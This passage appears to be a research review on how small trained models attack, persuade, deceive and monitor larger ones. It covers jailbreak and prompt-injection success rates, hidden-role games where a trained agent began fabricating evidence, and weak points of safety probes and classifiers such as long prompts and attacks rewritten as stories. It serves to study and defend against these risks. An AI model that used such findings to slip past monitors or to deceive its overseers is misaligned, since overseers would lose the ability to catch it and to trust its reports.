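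The improvement on particular kinds of attack was just as large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in one class that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's leading version, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which reach the target in a user's message rather than in material it reads. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it hadn't simply begun to refuse more requests.

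These figures show that retraining removes most of a particular attacker's advantage. Some of the robustness also extended beyond the training data. Wallace and colleagues had excluded the strongest half of certain attacks, several sets of tasks and all agentic coding from training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks on this material. This is a clear improvement, but between 11% and almost half of the attacks still appeared to work, though an unknown share of these reflects grading errors and ambiguous cases.

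The below-4% figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose methods it had been trained to resist. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure its success again. OpenAI plans stronger versions of GPT-Red but hasn't published that experiment. Wang and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment in Go, and further training restored much of their adversary's success against the updated KataGo.

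For language models, the closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who attacked two other versions of GPT-5.6. Within ten attempts, their attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker had trained on only one of the benchmark's three areas. Against Terra, it succeeded in 58% of cases in that area and between 32% and 45% in the other two.

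Two other trained attackers scored 0% on the same test against both versions of GPT-5.6. One used the method with which Wen and colleagues had achieved 72% success against GPT-5 a year earlier. The other used a newer method, which Yin and colleagues trained directly against these targets. Neither attacker ever found an attack that worked, so neither had a success to learn from. Timbers and colleagues gave the same explanation for the failure of their chess exploiter. Yin and colleagues solved this problem by changing which targets the attacker practised on, though several of their own alternatives still scored below 2%. A developer who had tried only the earlier methods could easily have concluded that the model was safe from small attackers.

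Yin and colleagues' result shows that a small model can still successfully attack two versions of a model family that was trained against a very strong attacker. It doesn't show that their four-billion-parameter attacker is better than GPT-Red. The two teams used different benchmarks, and Yin and colleagues set their targets to a medium level of reasoning, while Wallace and colleagues used roughly the high setting. OpenAI also doesn't give separate training figures for Luna and Terra, so they may have had less of the protective training than Sol.

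Retraining may also help the defender in a way that success rates don't measure. The attacker needs another round of queries for each new model, and the company decides when the target changes. An attacker now needs a more careful training method against GPT-5.6 than it did against GPT-5. Whether the required effort keeps rising depends on how well an old attacker works against the next model, and the results for GPT-6 Luna suggest that its success rate can start well above zero.

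### What a weak attacker gains from success

A capability margin is often meant to limit the harm that a weak system or its user can do alone. If the weak system can jailbreak a strong one, that limit no longer holds, because the strong model does the difficult work. The attacker's gain depends on how well the strong model performs once jailbroken. Elaborate jailbreaks can confuse the target and reduce its performance, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax.

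In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much performance models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five biology and science benchmarks. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined user would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

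| Model | Average loss relative to normal score | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 7.7% | 7.1 |

When jailbroken, Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did normally. This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks disguise the question with a code that only strong models can read reliably. The strongest jailbreak in the study, which Zhu and colleagues produced with another team's automated search method, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. They conclude that a company shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make its model much less capable.

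The evidence is limited because all the models came from one company, the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and most of the jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's safeguards. The jailbreaks also reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of them reduced performance by an average of 40%, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

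None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the study doesn't directly measure what a trained attacker would obtain. A 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found losses of over 90% for some attacks in which one language model rephrases the request for another, including two of the four methods that Panfilov and colleagues used. Those tests used older and weaker targets, and the rephrasing may have changed the question itself. A high attack success rate can therefore overstate how useful the answers are, so a study of trained attackers would need to measure both.

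In a prompt injection attack, the attacker usually wants one action rather than a good answer, and the agent already has the access needed to perform it. A hijacked agent can also keep doing its ordinary work. Under attack from the model that Chen and colleagues trained, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 42% of its users' tasks, compared with 48% without an attack. GPT-5 nano completed 90% under attack, compared with 80% without one. Chen and colleagues had favoured attacks that left the user's task undisturbed, and a user who got the expected result would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

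## Training models to persuade and deceive

Each of Wen and colleagues' attackers made roughly a hundred thousand attempts on a target model. Nobody can make that many attempts on one person, but a developer can record conversations with many people, see which ones changed minds and train a model on the results. Panfilov and colleagues found that social-science scores predicted attack success, and suspected that persuasion may be part of what makes a good attacker. If a small model could learn to persuade or deceive without becoming more capable in general, its low general score would be a poor measure of the risk it poses to the people or models it talks to.

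### Persuasion training against scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A model's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

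Larger models were more persuasive. Among the open models, which the team had tuned for conversation in the same way, ten times as much training computation added 1.8 points. Among models tuned by their own developers, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the 3.2 points that the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

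The team then tried two kinds of persuasion training on the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points on average across the two sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

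GPT-4o used an estimated 51 times as much training computation as the small Llama. Based on the trend for open models, that much extra computation should add about 3.1 points, so the reward model made up for roughly all of that difference.

However, the small model in the system that matched GPT-4o relied on a large one. The reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, read every conversation and picked every reply. Fine-tuning was the only persuasion training that changed the small model's own weights, and it had no detectable effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on proprietary models. Whether they could do so without renting a large model depends on how well a small reward model would choose replies, and the result with a GPT-4o reward model doesn't show that.

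The small system was also less persuasive than the best general-purpose model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In a later experiment, that model shifted people's views by 11.8 points, though the team had not trained it to persuade. Using a reward model to choose among the commercial models' candidate replies added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because the replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

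Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. Automated fact-checking, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The reward model lowered the accurate share by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models, while the fine-tuning that failed to increase persuasion raised it by 4.9. The accurate share was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

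The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive.

### Small persuaders working alone

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested a small model without a larger one choosing its replies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments, and had 835 people in the US read texts on ten political questions. On the study's agreement scale, the average change in attitude was 0.178 for the trained model's texts, 0.055 for GPT-4's and 0.056 for a neutral text.

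The threefold advantage over GPT-4 may partly reflect GPT-4's suspiciously weak performance. Its personalised arguments did no better than neutral text, whereas a single written message from GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points in the UK experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues also had no group that read texts from Llama without fine-tuning. Their baseline was the model trained only on conspiracy pages, which scored 0.103, and some of the later gain may have come from teaching that model to write ordinary arguments again. They also didn't preregister the study. It provides some evidence that fine-tuning can make a small model more persuasive to people, but only weak evidence that such a model is more persuasive than a good general-purpose model.

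The comparison is easier to run when the audience is another language model. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train persuaders with 3 billion parameters, always with Qwen2.5 7B as the listener. They gave some persuaders two extra components, one that lists the listener's likely objections and another that estimates how firmly the listener holds each. The table shows how many points each persuader moved three listeners on a 100-point scale, averaged over three sets of topics.

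| Persuader | Qwen2.5 7B (training listener) | Llama 3.1 8B (new listener) | Phi-4 (new listener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained with extra components | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
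| Llama 3.2 3B, trained with extra components | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Every trained persuader beat both large models on the listener used in training. The advantage carried over to Llama 3.1 8B as a listener, but less reliably to Phi-4. With Phi-4 as the listener, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the small Qwen model's score by five points and raised the small Llama model's by more than nine. The starting model therefore mattered as much as the training method, even though both starting models had the same number of parameters and did about equally well before training.

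People may not respond as these listeners do. Han and colleagues asked human experts to read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final opinion, and the experts agreed with the listener's own report 78% of the time. This shows that the reported opinions fit the conversations, but the experts weren't judging whether the arguments would have persuaded them. The result also doesn't hold for all language-model audiences. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes another 3-billion-parameter model that improved significantly with reinforcement learning but achieved smaller persuasion gains than frontier models.

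### General models against expert debaters

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and general-purpose models with no special persuasion training moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, 43 returning debaters improved by a statistically insignificant 1.0 point.

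The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the experimenters limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Much of the general models' advantage therefore came from the amount of information they could deliver, as the 2025 experiments had also suggested.

These general models had an effect of about 13 points, compared with 9 for the small Llama system, though the issues and control groups were different. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied substantially between studies, which is another reason for caution about comparing them, and suggests that the subject and the amount of interaction may be responsible. No one appears to have repeated the small-model comparison with people as the audience and a 2026 frontier model as the competitor.

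### Trained players of hidden-role games

Experiments on deception mostly use games, because researchers can check from the record who lied and who won. An early landmark was Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

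Cicero was a specialist, but its ranking is hard to interpret as a measure of deception. It combined a language model with a separate planning system, and reinforcement learning shaped its choice of moves rather than the wording of its messages, so it may have won mainly through good tactics. The league also had no large general-purpose model to compare it with.

In later experiments, researchers trained the language model itself, usually on hidden-role games such as Werewolf, another name for the Mafia game that Engels and colleagues used. The werewolves need to deceive the villagers, who try to detect the deception and vote them out. Models without this training had already improved at both roles as their general capability rose.

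Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates complete tasks and look for one imposter. The trained crewmates won more than three times as often as a 7-billion-parameter model playing the same role without that training. Both faced an imposter built from the small model, so the result doesn't show that the small model could catch a larger deceiver. When the imposters also trained against the crewmates, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The skill carried over to new room layouts and different numbers of players, but those were variations on the same game.

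In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned much larger models, Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters, on Werewolf games annotated by expert players. They then trained the larger one further on games among a varied group of models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but they don't name the one that produced their full-game results. They trained that model to play all the villagers at once and tested it against nine models, including several much larger ones.

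| Study and trained model | Role | Opponent | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 14B, fine-tuned on expert games | Both | GPT-4o | 56% |
| Ye and colleagues, 14B, fine-tuned on expert games | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% |
| Ye and colleagues, 72B, fully trained | Both | GPT-4o | 65% |
| Ye and colleagues, 72B, fully trained | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Ye and colleagues, 72B, fully trained | Werewolves | Experienced people | 7 of 10 |
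| Ye and colleagues, 72B, fully trained | Villagers | Experienced people | 5 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, size not given | Villagers | Qwen3.7-Max | 94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, size not given | Villagers | Kimi-K2.5 | 72% |

The 14-billion-parameter model's results are close enough to even that luck could explain them, since each comes from about 100 games. The larger model's lead is clearer. But its training partners included GPT-4o and Claude models, so these wins don't show that its skill carried over to new opponents. The games against people are better evidence that it did, although there were only 20.

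Zhang and colleagues tested the model against new opponents, and the lowest of its nine win rates was 72%. At the start of training, it had won only about 10% of its nine-player games. The improvement may have a cause other than better detection. All the villagers were copies of one model and the werewolves were copies of another, so a trained villager might have learned to suspect anyone who writes unlike itself. That trick would work against almost any other model. Sarkar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained all their crewmates together. The crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which won nearly every game against an imposter that hadn't adapted. The researchers prevented this by leaving one crewmate out of the training.

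Mixing models within each side also removes the clue. Ye and colleagues did this in 260 games, and their trained 72-billion-parameter model earned the highest rating. In 30 more mixed games that included people, it won 62%, while the human players averaged 54%. So at least for this model, the advantage doesn't depend on a whole team of copies.

These results are stronger evidence about detection than about deception by small models. Zhang and colleagues also trained small models for a deceptive role, a player who tries to draw votes away from the hidden werewolf. The werewolf team's win rate improved by 48% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but by only 4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They didn't compare either with a larger untrained model in the same role. They trained separately for Werewolf and Avalon, another hidden-role game, so their results can't show whether skill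 at one helps with the other. Ye and colleagues report that their model handled a new role, but that role was also in Werewolf.

### From voters and villagers to an overseer

An overseer has advantages that the people in the persuasion experiments mostly lacked. It can check logs, rerun the work, ask a second reviewer or refuse to decide until it has more evidence. It can also limit how much the supervised system writes. Limiting how much the general models wrote was enough to remove their lead over the coached debaters. The UK participants heard only one side of an issue and had no particular reason to verify it. A shift of 9 points in average agreement is politically important, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would approve a dangerous action.

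For a deception to continue, its effects also have to last. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. That is durable for conversations that averaged nine minutes, but an overseer who works with the same system every day has many chances to notice a contradiction.

In Werewolf, the villagers know that someone is lying and usually have only a few rounds to find out who, whereas an overseer may not know whether there is any deception to find. Deceiving an overseer could be easier, because a reviewer who has seen a thousand honest reports may stop looking carefully. But an overseer may be able to inspect actions directly, while villagers have little evidence beyond what players say and how they vote. A win rate in Werewolf could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

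Training against an overseer also requires feedback on whether a lie worked. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding models only for winning or losing did not reliably improve their play. Rewarding intermediate steps, such as identifying the game's hidden roles, led to steadier progress. A developer who builds a practice overseer can supply such feedback, but a system facing a real overseer would get far less of it, and one failed attempt might end the experiment.

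### Skill at deceiving and willingness to deceive

A model's skill at deception is how often it succeeds when it tries, and its willingness is how often it tries, especially when nobody has asked it to. Training can change either, so a higher overall rate of successful deception could come from more skill, more willingness or both.

Dalmiere and colleagues ran into this problem before their experiment began. They started with a Llama model whose refusals someone had already weakened, but it still declined to write persuasive text. They could train it to persuade only after the conspiracy training made it comply. An untrained version would have scored badly because it refused, no matter how well it could persuade.

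Games make models somewhat more willing to lie, because the rules require certain players to do so. Safety training may still leave a commercial model reluctant to lie, and its losses would then look like a lack of skill. The game experiments pitted trained specialists against GPT-4o and Claude with their ordinary safety training, so some of the specialists' lead may come from being less reluctant to lie.

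A model can also become more willing to deceive without anyone intending it. Sarkar and colleagues trained their crewmates to identify the imposter and convince the others, and never rewarded lying itself, but the crewmates began making up evidence when it helped get the right player voted out. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game. It would be a particular problem in a specialist overseer, because people need to be able to trust its reports.

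Testing a model before and after training, both with and without an instruction to deceive, would separate its skill at deception from its willingness to deceive. Its success rate when instructed measures skill, and how often it deceives without instruction measures willingness. Skill matters most if the threat is an outside attacker, who can instruct the model to deceive or train away its refusals. A company worried about its own model deceiving its staff needs both measurements, because a model that deceives well but only when instructed poses a different risk from one that deceives often but badly.

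## Small specialist monitors that guard larger models

Training made small models better at catching liars in *Among Us* and Werewolf, and AI companies use small trained monitors to protect their products. Such a monitor usually scores each exchange between a user and the large model, and flags those that score above a threshold its operator chooses. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so judging a monitor requires knowing both.

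### Classifiers trained on examples

The simplest monitor is a small language model fine-tuned on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. Real examples of people seeking help with chemical weapons are rare, so developers often generate them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method in which developers generate training data from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

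Anthropic's first system of this kind had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works across many queries.

The output classifier couldn't see the question, so it missed some answers that looked harmful only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. They fine-tuned it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, to guard Claude Opus 4, a much larger one. Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. A high-risk vulnerability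 was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares a specialist monitor with a general model prompted to do the same job. OpenAI fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters to judge content against written policies, which raised its accuracy on an internal test with several policies from 32.1% to 43.6%. That is about the same as gpt-5-thinking, a far more capable general model, which scored 43.2%. An untuned open model with 120 billion parameters scored 32.5%, so making the model six times larger made almost no difference. If the untuned models' scores are taken as what general capability predicts, specialisation added about 11 percentage points. Accuracy combines missed harms with false alarms,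 so these figures don't give a detection rate.

Size is also a poor predictor of performance among specialist guards. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 of them on 79,331 samples. A guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest detection rate, 84%, ahead of others with 12 and 20 billion. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard 10 to 40 times smaller than its rivals that came within 1.7 points of the best of them at recognising harmful prompts, with up to 16.6 times less delay. These comparisons between specialists suggest that training data and design matter more than size, but they don't show how a 2026 frontier model would perform.

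### Probes that read the guarded model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a very small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version, the probability that token $t$ belongs to a harmful exchange is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h_t+b)}}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The guarded model has already computed $h_t$ in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

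The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may start harmlessly, so training the probe to score its first words as harmful would produce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag.

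A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a large set of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the red-teaming exchanges got past it with harmful answers. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

In Anthropic's production-grade system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of their scores decides the outcome. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust system they tested. But at the exchange classifier's rate,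 one would expect only about two vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so finding one could easily be luck, and the gain in robustness is much less well established than the saving in compute.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with large models prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe looked for the same requests in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a model.

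| Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
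| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily because almost all real traffic is harmless. On this measure, even the best probe did slightly worse than both prompted models, Flash and Pro, and several other probes did much worse, although Kramár and colleagues say in places that their best probes outperform the prompted models. Coming close to the model it guards at a tiny fraction of the running cost is still a large gain for such a small specialist. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

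*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported advantage. Its probe has about 350,000 parameters and guards Beam, a model with 501 billion. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general model prompted for the task, detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.4% of the new harmless sessions. Running it on an extra graphics card slowed the system's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once.

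This comparison favours the probe, because the same language model labelled both the training and the test passages, using a long series of questions. The probe was trained on about a million of those labels, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one call per passage. Some of the probe's 20-point lead may therefore come from having learned how this particular model classifies borderline passages.

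### Borrowing the stronger model's understanding

A separate small classifier has to interpret the exchange by itself. Many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested used codes that only a large model can read reliably, and a small classifier may miss such attacks. A probe is less likely to miss them because the guarded model has already decoded the text, and the probe only has to recognise the result. The probe has almost no general capability, but the gap between it and the guarded model hardly matters when that model does the decoding. A probe may even work better on a more capable model if that model represents harmful requests more clearly.

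Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model's activations depend only on the text it has processed. A probe therefore gets no information that isn't already in the text, and an ideal classifier given the same text could do at least as well. A small classifier is far from ideal, so it still benefits when a strong model processes the text first.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations from a strong model's original run help a monitor more than activations from the same model rereading the text. The monitors had to tell whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Some used activations from when the model gave the answer, and others used activations from when it reread the conversation with different formatting or an added instruction. With the original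 activations, AUROC (the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, at most 0.014 above the best alternative. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the strong model process the text at all.

The original run mattered more when rewording the question changed the correct label. Oldfield and colleagues also used monitors that let the whole model process a question about the conversation, which makes them more powerful than ordinary probes. Their models had 12 to 32 billion parameters and chose between two answers without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for long agent sessions.

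Relying on the guarded model also has disadvantages. A jailbreak that confuses that model about what it is doing may confuse the probe as well. A probe also fits only one model's activations, so the company has to train another when it releases a new model. And if the guarded model itself were trying to evade the monitor, the probe would depend on signals from the model it was meant to catch. Alfano and colleagues tested misuse by users and did not resolve that last problem.

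### Verifiers trained against a stronger prover

In some tasks, the weaker system checks whether a stronger system's work is correct rather than whether it is harmful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small verifiers at OpenAI to do this for school mathematics problems. Unlike the debate judges in Engels and colleagues' study, these verifiers were trained for their task.

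In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers. Reinforcement learning then trained a much larger prover in two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions then became training data for the next verifier.

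Kirchner and colleagues measured progress mainly by how many training steps a sneaky prover needed to reliably fool the verifier, and this number rose over the rounds. Some attacks fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation until the fourth round. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted every attack after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 steps.

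Verifiers outside this range failed. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover of similar ability could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that different training settings might have fixed either problem. Still, the range is encouraging for small specialists, because a verifier needed some general capability but could be far less capable than the prover and still get better at resisting it.

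Because the prover was trained to be easy to check, it solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to find the answer and another to write a checkable proof of that answer.

People often justify weak verifiers by arguing that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper suggests that a verifier may therefore not need frontier-level ability. But a checker that approved every step would judge correctly the same share that the model had written correctly, so the comparison shows only that the models did better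 than approving everything.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a monitor's flags wrong. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of about 1,095 flags, or roughly 9%, would be correct.

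With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Raising detection to 100% would increase the share of correct flags to only 9.1%, whereas reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 49%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which is common in research, about one flag in 530 would be correct. Anthropic's production-grade system flagged 0.05% of all queries, or 500 in a million. If it caught every harmful query at the same base rate, a fifth of those flags would be correct, which is the highest share possible.

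Long agent sessions make the problem worse because a monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts. In a test on an agent under prompt injection, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new data. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but the example shows how a monitor can score well on average over all thresholds and still be useless at the threshold in use.

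General capability may help most by reducing false positives. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares general models of different strengths as judges of AI agents' actions. A small model detected about as many harmful actions as a stronger one, but the stronger judges raised fewer false alarms. Because harmful requests are so rare, fewer false alarms are a substantial advantage for a large model, if someone can afford to run it on the cases that matter.

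### Outside the training data

A specialist monitor performs best on cases like those it was trained on. Alfano and colleagues also tested their probe and Kimi K3 on other data, without changing the thresholds.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in new agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
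| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

On isolated requests, the probe led by only three points, down from 20, and raised twice as many false alarms. With false positives below 10%, Kimi K3 and two other general models separated harmful from harmless requests better overall than the probe. Kimi K3 also did better on coding sessions, though it judged each session as a whole while the probe checked every token. Specialisation therefore improved detection mainly in agent sessions.

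The Gemini probes failed more severely. An ordinary linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long ones because it averaged scores over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so the few harmful ones barely affected the result. Kramár and colleagues redesigned the probe to use the highest score from any short stretch of text, and it then missed only 3% without any training on long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data had also worked for another design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A monitor can therefore fail badly on a new kind of input and still be easy to fix once someone notices the failure.

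Broader training doesn't always solve the problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 32,460 labelled samples from 15 categories of harm and found that the categories interfere with one another when a single guard handles them all. It proposes a router that sends each conversation to an expert for that type of threat. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using a model that reasons from a written policy when the harm is new, the subject is subtle or there are few labelled examples, because a small classifier has the least to learn from in these situations.

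Small classifiers can generalise well. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with 149 million parameters that beat GPT-4 by 3.3% on data unlike its training data. GPT-4 was an old model by then. The classifier also looks up similar labelled requests in a database, so its operators can add examples of a new threat without retraining it.

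### Attacks developed against the monitor

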